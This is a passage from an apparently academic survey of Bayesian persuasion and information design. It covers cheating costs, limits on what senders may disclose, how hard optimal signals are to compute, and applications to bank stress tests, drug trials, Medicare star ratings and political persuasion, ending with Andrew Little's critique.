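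At lower costs, even a pass mark set at the highest possible margin does not deter all manufacturers from cheating. The regulator then has to approve some non-compliant cars at random, so that their manufacturers prefer not to cheat. At γ = 1.3, a car just over the legal limit passes 13 percent of the time. At γ = 1, the regulator must also reject a fifth of compliant cars, because a higher chance of approval would lead the makers of the dirtiest cars to cheat.

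| Cost of cheating, γ | Pass mark at the legal limit | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 77% |

The percentages are the regulator's payoff as a share of what she would get if she knew every car's emissions. The zeros arise because every manufacturer would cheat to reach a pass mark set at the limit. A pass would then not justify approval, because the average car violates the limit.

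If cheating were free, she would learn nothing from any test of this kind. She can do better if she can detect how much the manufacturer has cheated, because she can then give a good result less weight the more he cheated to get it. This requires more than two messages, so a rule that allowed only "pass" and "fail" would leave her worse off.

Cheating also limits tests that run over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who keeps a worker on probation and cannot commit to future decisions. A bad worker can pay to imitate a good one, and the employer has to test less intensively to deter this. She uses tests that can produce only passes, which lead to hiring, or only failures, which lead to firing, except at beliefs that stay constant while no news arrives. If she could commit, she would use the same test throughout.

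### When a restriction helps the receiver

The courtroom examples, all with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, show how differently restrictions divide the benefit of the evidence.

| Restriction on the prosecutor | Conviction rate | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| None, or at most two messages | 60% | 70% |
| Information costs 4.5 per unit | 40% | 70% |
| One imperfect test, which he may garble | 55% | 70% |
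| The same test, shown as it is | 41% | 83% |
| Must match a source that is right 83% of the time | 47% | 83% |
| A fifth of defendants must reach a belief of 0.9 | 44% | 86% |

The judge gains only in the last three rows, where the prosecutor can't keep reducing the accuracy of a "guilty" report until she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Limiting what he can find out does not stop him from doing this. Ichihashi (2019) proves in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* that no such limit changes the receiver's payoff when there are two actions, the sender prefers the same one in every state, and he can garble whatever he learns.

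Limiting what the sender can learn can help the receiver if their interests partly agree. One of Ichihashi's examples has three equally likely states, which could be three kinds of customer in a shop. The product suits the first kind, who gains 1 from buying it, while the other two lose 1. The seller earns 1 from each of the first two but loses 1 on the third, who returns the product. If he can tell all three apart, he recommends it to the first two, and customers gain nothing on average. If a privacy rule lets him learn only whether the product suits the customer, he can't recommend it to the second kind without also recommending it to the third. His gain from the second would then be cancelled by his loss on the third, so he has no reason to mislead either, and the average customer's payoff rises from 0 to 1/3.

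A ceiling can also help the receiver when the sender always wants the same action, provided the sender doesn't know the receiver's threshold. Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser (2026), in *Delegated Information Provision*, study this case for a continuous state and an S-shaped payoff, where an unrestricted sender uses upper censorship. They prove that some ceiling always makes the receiver strictly better off, unless the unrestricted sender would reveal nothing. Under the best ceiling, the sender reveals low states exactly, pools a middle range and pools the top range separately. Compared with the sender's unrestricted choice, this gives the receiver worse information about the middle states and better information about the top ones, so it is neither more nor less informative overall.

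In the example from the section on unknown preferences, where buyers have triangular thresholds, an unrestricted seller reveals the exact quality if it is below 0.23 and pools all higher qualities. The best ceiling for buyers is a pass-fail test with a pass mark of 0.29, which does not reveal the exact quality in any range.

| Most informative test allowed | Share of buyers who buy | Buyers' gain, as a share of the gain from full disclosure |
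|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 55% |
| Pass-fail with a mark of 0.29 | 54% | 67% |
| Pass-fail with a mark of 0.40 | 53% | 50% |

With a mark of 0.29, the seller could still pass some of the products that fail, but he can no longer pick out the better ones, and a random selection would lower the average quality of the passing products too much. With a mark of 0.40, the failing products are better on average, so he labels about a quarter of them "pass". Buyers then do worse than they would with no restriction. A regulator who sets the mark too high can therefore harm the buyers she wants to protect, and to set it correctly she needs to know the distribution of their thresholds.

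## How hard the optimal signal is to compute

The examples so far have few enough states and actions to solve by hand. Concavification becomes impractical in larger problems because it requires the sender's payoff at every possible belief. With two states, a belief is a single number, and with three it is a point in a triangle. With ten states, a grid that records each probability to the nearest percent has about 4.3 trillion points. After computing his payoff at each point, the sender would still have to find the lowest concave surface that lies on or above all of those payoffs.

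### The linear programme for one receiver

The sender can avoid the grid because he needs only one message for each action. Let σ(a | θ) be the probability that he recommends action a in state θ, let ψ(θ) be the prior, and let v and u be the sender's and receiver's payoffs. He chooses σ to maximise

Σ ψ(θ) × σ(a | θ) × v(a, θ)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, subject to two kinds of constraint:

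- For every action a he might recommend and every alternative b, Σ ψ(θ) × σ(a | θ) × [u(a, θ) − u(b, θ)] ≥ 0, where the sum runs over the states. This is obedience.
- In every state, the probabilities σ(a | θ) are not negative and add up to 1.

With S states and n actions, the programme has S × n variables, n(n − 1) obedience constraints and S equations. The prosecutor's programme has four variables, two obedience constraints and two equations. The equations remove two variables, which leaves x and y from the first section, the probabilities of recommending conviction for a guilty and an innocent defendant. If the obedience constraint for conviction, 0.3x ≥ 0.7y, holds, so does the one for acquittal. The pairs (x, y) that satisfy the constraints form a triangle.

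| Corner of the triangle | Signal | Conviction rate, 0.3x + 0.7y |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 0 | Silence | 0 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | Full disclosure | 0.3 |
| x = 1, y = 3/7 | Prosecutor's optimum | 0.6 |

A linear programme like this one always has an optimal solution at a corner, so the answer is 0.6.

Standard software does the same for much larger problems. A regulator with 100 possible bank scores and three levels of funding has 300 variables, six obedience constraints and 100 equations, which a laptop can easily solve. Software is unnecessary when there are two actions and the sender always wants the same one. He recommends that action in every state where the receiver gains from it, then adds the other states in order of his gain per unit of her loss, highest first, until she is indifferent between following the recommendation and ignoring it.

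### When the state is a list of attributes

The number of states grows very quickly when each state describes several things at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) gives the example of a financial adviser whose client will buy one of several stocks. The client cares about short-term returns, and each stock's is equally likely to be low (0), moderate (slightly more than 1) or high (2). The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for stocks with moderate short-term returns and 0 for the others.

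Two stocks give nine states, and each further stock triples the number. Twenty stocks give about 3.5 billion states and a programme with 70 billion variables. Dughmi, in the survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, calls the programme impractical unless the prior covers only a few states, listed explicitly.

A huge programme can still have a simple solution. The adviser should recommend a moderate stock if there is one, and otherwise a stock at random. The client follows this advice because a moderate stock is worth slightly more to her than an even chance of a low or a high one. With two stocks, the adviser's payoff is 5/9, compared with 1/3 from revealing either nothing or everything.

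To find out when such shortcuts exist, Dughmi and Xu compare three ways of describing the prior.

If the stocks are independent and have the same distribution, an algorithm can find the exact optimum in polynomial time. Since the stocks are interchangeable, the sender only has to choose how likely each type is for the recommended stock and for the others. With three types, this means six numbers, however many stocks there are. The hard part is determining which sets of numbers a signal can produce. Auction theorists had already solved a version of this problem, with bidders instead of stocks and winning the auction instead of being recommended.

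A simpler method labels each stock "high" or "low" without looking at the others. With two stocks, the adviser labels every moderate stock "high" and any other stock "high" with probability 1/4. At least one stock is labeled "high" three quarters of the time, and a stock labeled "high" is moderate with probability 2/3, so the adviser's payoff is 0.5 instead of 0.56. Dughmi and Xu prove that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the optimum if payoffs are never negative.

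If the stocks are independent but have different distributions, computing the sender's best average payoff is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm could still make the right recommendation in each state without computing that average. Dughmi points out that some optimal auctions are easy to run even though their expected revenue is #P-hard to compute, and leaves open whether the same is true of persuasion.

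In the most general case, the payoffs can be related in any way, and the sender can only draw sample states from the prior. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It mixes the true state in at random among a large number of sampled states.
2. It solves the linear programme as if these were the only states and all were equally likely, but allows small violations of obedience.
3. It sends the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state.

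The sender's payoff is then within ε of the optimum, and the time needed depends on ε and the number of actions, but not on the number of states. But the sample size in Dughmi and Xu's proof is large: 256n²/ε⁴ × log(4n/ε) for n actions and payoffs between −1 and 1. With two actions and an ε of 0.1, this is about 45 million states for each recommendation. Smaller samples may work in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

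### What relaxed obedience asks of the receiver

The sampling method requires the receiver to follow a recommendation even when another action would be better for her by up to ε. With an ε of 0.1, the judge would have to convict even when the probability of guilt is only 0.45. If she convicts only when the probability is at least 0.5, she may ignore every recommendation to convict, and the prosecutor gets no convictions. Yang and Zhang's receiver also accepts nearly best actions, but their sender plans for her to choose the one that is worst for him. Dughmi and Xu's sender assumes she will choose the one he recommends.

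The prosecutor could protect himself by aiming for a belief slightly above 0.5, but Dughmi and Xu prove that this kind of adjustment does not work in general. If an algorithm must satisfy obedience exactly and come reasonably close to the optimum, no fixed number of samples is enough for every prior, even with two states and two actions. The receiver knows the prior exactly, but the sender has only samples from it, which may not distinguish between two very similar priors that require different recommendations.

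### Private and public messages

The number of possible combinations of recommendations also grows exponentially with the number of receivers. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) studies this problem when each receiver's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do and the sender's payoff never falls when one more receiver acts.

If messages are private, the sender can find the optimum efficiently exactly when he can efficiently solve a simpler problem. Each receiver has a positive or negative bonus, and the sender must pick the group that maximises his payoff plus the group's total bonus. This is easy if his payoff depends only on how many receivers act, because he can take the receivers with the largest bonuses for each group size and then compare the sizes. It is also easy if each additional receiver adds more to his payoff when more others act. If each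 adds less when more others act, an efficient algorithm can get within a small error of 63 percent of the optimum. Babichenko and Barman had earlier shown that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP.

The optimal signal is much harder to compute when messages are public. Even if the sender only wants as many receivers as possible to act, it is NP-hard to find a signal that guarantees any fixed share of the optimum. A public message gives every receiver the same belief, so the sender must find beliefs that persuade many of them at once.

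*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) illustrates this search with an example. A candidate holds one of three equally likely positions, and each of three voters likes a different one. A voter gets 1 if the candidate wins and holds her position, −1 if he wins and holds another, and −1/4 if his rival wins. If his campaign reveals nothing, each voter expects −1/3 from him and prefers the rival. If it reveals his position, he gets one vote. But if it truthfully announces one position that he does not hold, two voters expect 0 from him, and he always wins two votes to one.

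With many voters and positions, there may be no obvious announcement of this kind. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that finding a good one takes more than polynomial time in some elections, even if the voters tolerate small violations of obedience and the campaign accepts any fixed share of the optimum. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is widely used and stronger than P ≠ NP. They also give a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm.

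Computing the optimal signal is manageable when there are few states. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, observes that each receiver divides the space of beliefs into a part where she acts and a part where she doesn't. With three states, this space is a triangle, and 100 receivers divide it with at most 100 lines into at most 5,051 regions. Each region corresponds to one combination of actions, so the sender can ignore almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. This works for any sender's payoff as long as the receivers' payoffs contain no exact coincidences. With ten states, however, there can be about 2 trillion regions.

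When the number of states is small and fixed, the public problem can be easier than the private one, though it usually gives the sender a lower payoff. Having few states doesn't help in the same way with private messages, because each receiver can hold a different belief. If each additional receiver is worth less to the sender than the last, the private problem is hard to approximate even with two states.

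### Structures that recent algorithms exploit

In many companies, supervisors see what their subordinates receive, so messages are neither fully private nor fully public. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies hierarchies in which each person has at most one direct supervisor, and supervisors see every message sent to anyone below them. In one example, a supplier's product is good or bad with equal probability, and the supplier gets a payoff of 1 if at least two of three managers buy it. Manager 1 buys if they believe the probability that the product is good is at least 1/2, and the other two require at least 2/3.

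| Who sees other managers' messages | Supplier's best payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 |
| Manager 1 sees the messages to managers 2 and 3 | 5/6 |
| The same, and manager 2 also sees the messages to manager 3 | 3/4 |

In the second row, the supplier recommends the product to manager 2 alone a third of the time and to manager 3 alone another third, whether it is good or bad. In the remaining third, he recommends it to both if it is good and to neither if it is bad. Manager 1 buys when she sees a single recommendation, because the product is then equally likely to be good or bad. So at least two managers buy unless there is no recommendation, which happens in a third of bad cases.

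Zabarnyi gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for receivers in a hierarchy when there are two states and the sender cares only about how many receivers act. For each receiver, the algorithm tracks only her belief and the number of receivers below her who act. It can produce the messages for any given case, even though a full description of the signal might be exponentially long. If a receiver's action is worth more to the sender when more of the others act, the problem is NP-hard even when the hierarchy consists of separate chains of three receivers. A simple method guarantees a third of the optimum for such chains. With private messages, the problem can be solved exactly for the same payoffs. If a receiver can have two separate supervisors, the problem becomes hard even when the sender cares only about how many receivers act.

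*Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies states made up of many independent parts, each observed by a separate source, when the receiver cares about the sum. For example, suppose a buyer will buy two components if their expected total value is at least 0, and each is worth 1 or −2 with equal probability. A vendor who sees both components can get her to buy 3/4 of the time by recommending the purchase unless both are bad. If each supplier reports only on its own component, the vendor can get her to buy at most 3/5 of the time, by having one supplier say nothing and the other pass all its good components and a fifth of its bad ones.

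When the buyer has a known threshold, separate reports provably achieve at least 1/36 of the square of the joint payoff, and a polynomial-time algorithm can construct them. For the two components, this guarantees only 1.6 percent, so the bound is a poor guide to the actual loss, but it doesn't get worse as the number of suppliers grows.

Simpler rules can be harder to optimise. *Explainable Information Design* (2025) proves that finding the best rule with a limited number of intervals is NP-hard even for simple payoff functions. Linear programming works when randomisation is allowed because the sender can average two signals to get a third, but the average of two interval rules is usually not an interval rule. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for finding a nearly optimal rule.

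Other algorithms exploit smooth payoffs or a small number of states. *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (2026) replaces a continuous problem with a finite linear programme, which is accurate if the sender's payoff never changes too abruptly. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) divides the space of beliefs into regions where the receiver's best action stays the same, as Xu does. With n actions and m states, its running time grows like n raised to the power 2m². This is polynomial for a fixed number of states, but the method may still be too slow to use, since ten actions and three states already give 10¹⁸.

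### Where computation is a real obstacle

Economists' models of courts, banks and schools usually have a few actions and either a few states or a state that is a single number, so the linear programme is small and computation is rarely the main problem. The sender is much more likely to choose a bad signal because he has the wrong prior or threshold, and a slight error in either can make the prosecutor lose every case. A sender who already needs a safety margin against such errors loses little by using an approximate algorithm.

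Computation matters more when a platform chooses among many products with different characteristics, or when a campaign makes public announcements to a varied audience. It can also be a serious obstacle when receivers influence one another. In *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games* (2025), a sender facing n people can guarantee 1/n of his best payoff by designing the signal for whichever single person gives him the most. Guaranteeing a substantially larger share is NP-hard. A receiver's private information also makes the problem harder. The algorithm in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) takes time exponential in the number of states multiplied by the number of private messages she might have seen, and the paper leaves open whether a polynomial-time method exists, even for two actions.

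These hardness results concern the worst case, and they can make a simple rule more attractive. Dughmi reports that in road networks where delays rise linearly with traffic, total travel time under full disclosure is always at most 4/3 of what it would be under the best public signal. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP. A planner might still find a better signal for a particular network, but has good reason to start with full disclosure.

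The receiver also has to know that a complicated signal's recommendations are worth following. Dughmi suggests that a sender could publish the algorithm's source code and let receivers audit its recommendations statistically. An investor could then check whether past advice was good on average without solving the optimisation problem herself.

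## How the model fares in applied settings

The judge's prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5 are invented. A bank regulator or a drug company that wants to use the model needs real values and a way to commit to the rule they imply. Five settings differ a good deal in how well they meet these requirements.

| Setting and sender | What binds the sender | What he has to know | Signals he can use | Type of work |
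|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests, bank regulator | A duty to publish results | How investors respond, and what banks know about themselves | Scores, probably without lotteries | Theory |
| Grades, school | A published grading scale | What employers require | Letter or number grades | Theory |
| Drug trials, drug company | Registration of trial designs | What the regulator requires | Trials with standard error rates | Theory, with data on late reporting |
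| Health plan ratings, public insurer | Published scoring rules | What enrollees value and what quality costs | Stars for measured quality | Estimates from market data |
| Route advice, traffic planner | Software | Drivers' beliefs about the roads | Private recommendations | Theory and simulation |

### Bank stress tests

After the 2008 crisis, central banks began regularly testing whether banks could withstand future shocks. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, the US Congress required the Federal Reserve to disclose the results but let regulators choose how much detail to give. This disclosure requirement does not commit the regulator to a complete scoring rule.

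*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) assumes that a bank regulator can commit to a disclosure rule. In the model, a bank suffers a loss if its capital falls below a critical level of 1. It can insure itself by selling a risky asset at the value investors expect it to have, but this helps only if the price is at least 1. When the average asset is worth more than 1, the regulator should disclose nothing, because every bank can then sell at a high enough price. Revealing which banks are weak would leave those banks uninsured. When the average is below 1, no bank can insure itself unless the regulator discloses something.

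Suppose there are 40 strong banks with assets worth 1.2 on average, 40 weak ones at 0.9 and 20 very weak ones at 0.6. Each asset turns out to be worth 0.15 more than its average with probability 0.8, and 0.6 less with probability 0.2. The average over all banks is 0.96, and no bank knows its own condition.

| Disclosure rule | Banks expected to stay above the critical level |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 64 |
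| Reveal every bank's condition | 72 |
| Pass the strong and weak banks | 80 |
| Pass the strong, the weak and a random half of the very weak | 90 |
| Pass the strong and very weak banks | 92 |

The best rule gives failing grades to the banks in the middle. Each strong bank raises the average of the passing group enough to offset 0.2 units of shortfall, so the regulator can offset 8 units in total. Passing a weak bank uses 0.1 units, but that bank would have survived four times in five anyway. Passing a very weak bank uses 0.4 units, but that bank would otherwise have had no chance. The regulator therefore saves more banks per unit by passing the very weak ones.

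If shocks are normally or uniformly distributed, the ranking reverses and an ordinary pass mark is optimal. The regulator therefore has to know the distribution of shocks, including the rare large losses on which he has the least data. Goldstein and Leitner also show that a pass mark is optimal if stronger banks have sufficiently better investment opportunities.

The regulator can save fewer banks if the banks know their own condition. Suppose staying above the critical level is worth an extra 0.5 to a bank. Selling removes a strong bank's 20 percent risk of falling below that level, which is worth 0.1, so the bank will not sell for less than 1.1. The passing group must therefore average 1.1, so the regulator can include only eight very weak banks, and the expected number of safe banks drops from 92 to 80. If there are several kinds of strong bank, the regulator may also need several passing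 grades, because each kind has its own minimum price.

If weak banks fail the regulator's test while very weak ones pass, a weak bank would gain by throwing assets away. To rule this out, Goldstein and Leitner require that stronger banks never do worse than weaker ones, and they also ban randomisation. The optimal rule then usually has two cut-offs, though in some cases it is full disclosure. In the example where banks don't know their condition, the two requirements reduce the number of safe banks from 92 to 80.

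Goldstein and Leitner treat the market as a single receiver. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study many investors who each have private information about a bank. These investors may all refuse to lend because each expects the others to refuse, and the regulator plans for the worst such outcome. Inostroza and Pavan prove that the regulator's best announcement leads every investor to the same decision but leaves each unsure why the others made it. When a bank passes, for example, an investor cannot tell whether the others lend because the bank is sound or because they expect one another to lend.

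A pass-or-fail result is enough if investors who were more optimistic than others before the announcement always remain so after it. Otherwise, the regulator may gain from publishing more detail. The regulator's aims partly determine whether the banks that pass should be the strongest ones. If he values preventing every default equally, he may do better with a rule that passes some banks and fails stronger ones, because gaps in the passing range make it harder for investors to work out the bank's condition together.

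These models assume that investors know the scoring rule, but regulators have a reason to hide part of it from banks. Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, find that banks game a test when they know its model, but secrecy can make them avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can correct this by making a secret test easier, though some disclosure may still be better if capital shortfalls do little harm or banks like risk. On the timing of disclosure, Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, propose an alert that promptly warns of a coming disaster. Investors then do best to wait for the alert, which eliminates panics about sound banks.

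None of this work estimates how much a better disclosure rule would achieve. Goldstein and Leitner cite studies in which market prices react to stress-test results, so investors learn something new from them. But they point out that the US tests of 2009 came with a government guarantee of capital for banks that could not raise it privately. The published results may have worked mainly by making that guarantee believable, and researchers can't separate the two effects using the price reactions.

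### School grades and drug trials

A school's grading scale lasts for years and covers every student, so it resembles the model's advance choice of a signal. Employers can usually check only the distribution of grades. Lin and Liu's result implies that whether this check stops the school from departing from its scale depends on which students it would rather place. Many employers also rely on the same scale. If their hiring thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the school places no more students with coarse grades than with exact ones, just as the prosecutor gained nothing from persuading judges with evenly spread thresholds.

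Drug companies have less freedom to design a signal, since approval depends on trials with conventional error rates, but they may have more freedom to choose how many trials to run. Suppose a drug works with probability 0.3 and the regulator approves it if she thinks that probability is at least 0.5. The only available trial is positive for 80 percent of drugs that work and 5 percent of those that don't. The company runs the trial several times and submits one positive result if it gets any. The regulator knows how many trials the company ran but sees only that result.

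| Trials run | Drugs approved | How often the regulator is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 92% |
| 5 | 46% | 84% |
| 10 | 58% | 72% |
| 11 | 0 | 70% |

The second trial helps both sides because it identifies good drugs that the first one missed. With ten trials, the company gets close to the 60 percent that an unrestricted sender could achieve, although every trial is strict. With eleven, a positive result would be too weak to justify approval. This is the selective disclosure that Arieli and Stewart study, except that the company cannot choose the test.

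If the regulator thought the company had run one trial when it had run ten, she would put the chance that the drug works at 87 percent instead of 52 percent. Registering every trial in advance would correct her mistake about the number of trials, and publishing every result would end the selective reporting. The earlier figures on missed deadlines suggest that registration does not ensure publication, but they do not distinguish hidden bad results from ordinary results that were published late.

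### Star ratings for health insurance

The most detailed use of data comes from Medicare Advantage, the part of the US public insurance system in which private insurers offer plans. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) gives plans one to five stars, in half-star steps, for five kinds of quality. Its rule for converting quality into stars has changed every year since 2009. *Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (Vatter 2025) uses these changes to estimate what enrollees value and what better quality costs insurers, and then calculates a better rule.

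The new rule would raise total welfare by the equivalent of 3.7 monthly premiums. More than half of this gain comes from insurers improving their plans rather than from enrollees choosing better among existing ones. A simple pass-fail certificate would achieve 98 percent of the gain.

A vague rating can improve quality. Suppose an insurer's profit is 4 at quality level 6, 3 at level 8 and 1 at level 0, while level 8 would be best for society. If buyers see the exact quality, the insurer chooses 6. It ignores part of the benefit of higher quality, because many of its customers would have bought the plan anyway. If buyers see only whether quality reaches 8, they assume that an uncertified plan has a quality of 0, since nobody would pay for improvements that buyers can't see. The insurer then chooses 8, because it earns 3 there and only 1 at level 0.

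An insurer chooses its quality after seeing the rating rule, whereas the defendant's guilt in the prosecutor's problem does not depend on the investigation. The regulator's choice of rule therefore changes the prior as well as how it is split into posteriors.

An earlier draft, Vatter (2022), breaks the results down further, though some of its figures changed before publication. In the draft, 22 percent of plans had a lower-rated rival that enrollees would have preferred. Enrollees lost about $186 a year from poor information, and 95 percent of this came from such misrankings, so a finer star scale would have helped little. CMS gave heavy weight to managing chronic conditions, while enrollees cared more about good hospitals.

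The draft's proposed rule has five grades instead of nine and puts all low and medium quality in the bottom one. At existing quality levels, 63 percent of contracts would have received one star, but the predicted share falls to 27 percent once insurers respond. The rule produces 7 percent more welfare than full disclosure when insurers can change their quality, although full disclosure would produce about 58 percent more than the rule if quality were fixed. The rule's advantage disappears in markets with about five competing insurers, because competition already pushes them to invest in quality.

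Vatter's most persuasive explanation for why CMS did not use a rule like the new one, if it is so much better, is that CMS may be cautious. The existing stars are nearly optimal for a regulator who doesn't know what enrollees value, cannot influence their beliefs and wants to maximise welfare in the worst case. The same data can support the view that CMS made a serious mistake or that it was guarding against one, depending on how much it knew about enrollees' preferences.

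The estimates also assume a particular form for demand and costs, and that enrollees understand the rule. *What's behind that five-star rating*, Vatter's 2023 policy brief for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, adds that whoever publishes scores should have no conflict of interest with consumers. The application with the best data is therefore one where the sender has little reason to mislead anyone. This makes commitment easier to believe, but there is no comparable evidence for problems like the prosecutor's, in which sender and receiver want different things.

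Insurers can also influence the rating itself. CMS pays them bonuses linked to quality ratings, and these payments grew from $3 billion in 2015 to over $12 billion in 2025, according to Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation that wants to reform the programme. It warns that insurers combine plans strategically to raise their scores, and it finds little evidence that the bonus scheme helps people choose. In Vatter's data, new enrollees were about 20 percent more likely to pick a five-star plan than an otherwise equal two-star one. Both findings can be right, since people may follow star ratings even if the ratings rank plans badly.

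### Route advice

A navigation service can send each driver a private message and randomise freely, so it faces few of the limits that constrain a court or a bank regulator. Drivers also learn how long their journeys took, which gives the service a reputation to protect. The main difficulty is that the service may not know what a driver already believes, since the driver may have a second app open or a firm opinion about a particular bridge. Hu and Ferguson's results on such differences in belief come from randomly generated networks, so they do not show how many real drivers would follow the service's recommendations.

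### Testing for persuasion in data

Vatter's estimates help a regulator design ratings, but they don't test whether anyone already behaves like the model's sender. Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, proposes a test that works even if the analyst can't observe the sender and doesn't know what he wants. The analyst does need to know the prior, the receiver's payoffs, and how often the receiver takes each action in each state.

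The prosecutor who had only one forensic test, positive for 90 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones, had to show the raw result. Of 1,000 defendants, the judge convicts 270 guilty and 140 innocent ones, and acquits 30 guilty and 560 innocent ones. The first part of Mensch's test requires each verdict to be right for the group that receives it. Both verdicts meet this requirement, because 66 percent of the convicted defendants are guilty, compared with 5 percent of the acquitted.

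The second part of the test is whether another signal could produce the same verdicts in each state while leaving the judge at her prior in some cases. In this example, such a signal could split the 590 acquitted defendants into 490 who are certainly innocent and 100 of whom 30 are guilty. The judge would still acquit them all, so no sender's payoff would change. But she would be at her prior of 0.3 for those 100, and a sender who gains from persuasion could do better by running the original signal on them again. The original signal therefore cannot have been optimal for any such sender. The prosecutor's textbook optimum passes the test because the judge is certain about everyone she acquits and only just willing to convict the rest.

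The test is also hard to use when the sender has a limited choice of signals. The prosecutor in the example may have done the best he could with the only forensic test in existence, yet the data reject persuasion because Mensch's hypothesis lets the sender choose any signal. Kamenica and colleagues, in their 2021 editorial, name stress tests, quality certification and clinical trials as areas where signals are limited, and these are the areas where an analyst would most like to apply the test. The analyst would also need to know the true state in each case, which is realistic for bank failures but much less so for guilt.

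Mensch describes non-experimental empirical work on Bayesian persuasion as "quite sparse" and names two examples: Vatter's paper and one by Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2026), who look for the best way to divide products into a few rating grades. Both papers assume a specific functional form and allow only a limited set of signals.

### Little's critique

The political scientist Andrew Little thinks this shortage of evidence reflects a problem with the approach. His *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (2023) compares commitment with four other reasons why a rational person might listen to someone who wants to influence her. The message may be costly to send unless it is true, the two may share some interests, she may be able to verify what he says, or he may care about his reputation. The number of Google Scholar results for "Bayesian persuasion" rose from almost none for 2012 to nearly as many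 as for "costly signaling" for 2021. The results for the other theories included many empirical papers, but those for Bayesian persuasion were almost entirely theoretical.

Little's criticism of the theory itself begins with the condition that commitment is valuable only if the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, at least over some range. A politician who just wants voters to think well of him, with no threshold to reach, may therefore gain nothing from commitment. Little accepts that many political decisions have a threshold, such as whether to vote for someone or resist an invasion, but notes that the sender must then have a good idea of where it is.

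He also objects to defending the commitment assumption by citing models in which reputation or verifiable evidence gives the sender the same payoff. Such models justify using commitment as a convenient shortcut, but they don't show that real senders persuade because they are committed. The shortcut doesn't distinguish between these mechanisms, so an empirical researcher who wants to know why a message worked would still need to find out which one was present.

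Little's last complaint is that the theory has produced no clear insight that people can use without the mathematics. He considers three candidates:

- Commitment helps the sender and may help the receiver. Game theorists knew this kind of result long before, and in some settings a committed sender communicates less.
- Commitment is worth more when payoffs are convex. Little finds this interesting but hard to apply to politics.
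- A sender who reports good news more often makes each report less convincing. He thinks this is important, but models without commitment contain it too.

The third point is fair about the qualitative trade-off, but the model also calculates the most that the sender can win. That number is useful only where the prior and the threshold are known, so this defence of the model still faces the practical difficulty that Little identifies.

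### Campaigns, partisan media and lobbying

Little tests the competing explanations on three kinds of political persuasion. The commitment assumption fits election campaigns worst, because a candidate under pressure can hardly bind himself not to exaggerate. Since everyone also knows that he wants votes, theory predicts that he will persuade nobody without some other mechanism. This roughly matches a meta-analysis of 49 field experiments by Kalla and Broockman, which found that contacting voters in general elections had minimal effects. Other studies found small to moderate effects from television advertising in the United States, mail and phone calls in Italy, and street banners in Spain. In Little's account, shared interests and verifiable facts explain such effects. The Italian campaign, for example, gave voters hard information about the candidates. These field experiments measure whether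 messages change votes, not whether a campaign chose the best signal it could commit to.

Partisan and state-controlled media fit the model better. Owners usually give editors general guidance instead of dictating every story, and this guidance works like a rule for how often to slant the news. An outlet that slants it too often loses credibility and perhaps viewers. But concern for reputation would produce the same restraint, so restraint doesn't prove that an outlet has committed to a rule.

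The model also has trouble explaining studies of Fox News, which find that watching the channel makes people more conservative in their attitudes as well as their votes. Bayes plausibility allows votes to shift on average, just as the prosecutor raises convictions from zero to 60 percent, but it doesn't allow average beliefs to shift. Little argues that beliefs shift because viewers don't fully account for the channel's selection of stories, and he cites direct evidence of this among heavy viewers.

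Average beliefs can also move without any such mistake. Bayes plausibility concerns the average belief that viewers themselves expect, so if their prior was wrong, accurate information will shift their average belief in a predictable direction. Alonso and Câmara's politician relied on this when he expected a pilot study to raise the bureaucrat's average effort. The Fox News results therefore count against the model with a correct common prior, but they do not rule out Bayesian viewers in general. Little's explanation is more convincing because there is direct evidence of selection neglect.

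Whether lobbying involves persuasion is often unclear, since a donation may buy a politician's vote without changing what the politician believes. When lobbyists provide information, they spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them, which fits theories based on shared interests. Little does not use commitment to explain lobbying, but he accepts the commitment assumption for someone who commissions a study whose result the receiver is bound to see, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist does. Their example therefore describes one activity of lobbyists and does not cover a lobbyist who can hide an unwelcome study.

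### Replies and later work

Little concedes in his article that the sender's behaviour does not change much if commitment fails only occasionally, and that the commitment assumption suits durable institutions better than individual conversations. The payoff under commitment also remains an upper bound on the sender's payoff when commitment fails, though this doesn't explain how anyone persuades.

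The appeal to institutions has a drawback that Little mentions only in a note. A lasting rule affects many people over a long time, and their thresholds will differ, which often reduces the sender's potential gain. In the earlier example of a seller facing varied buyers, the best disclosure rule raised sales by only five percentage points. A rating agency may find a gain of that size worthwhile, but a field study would need a large sample to detect it.

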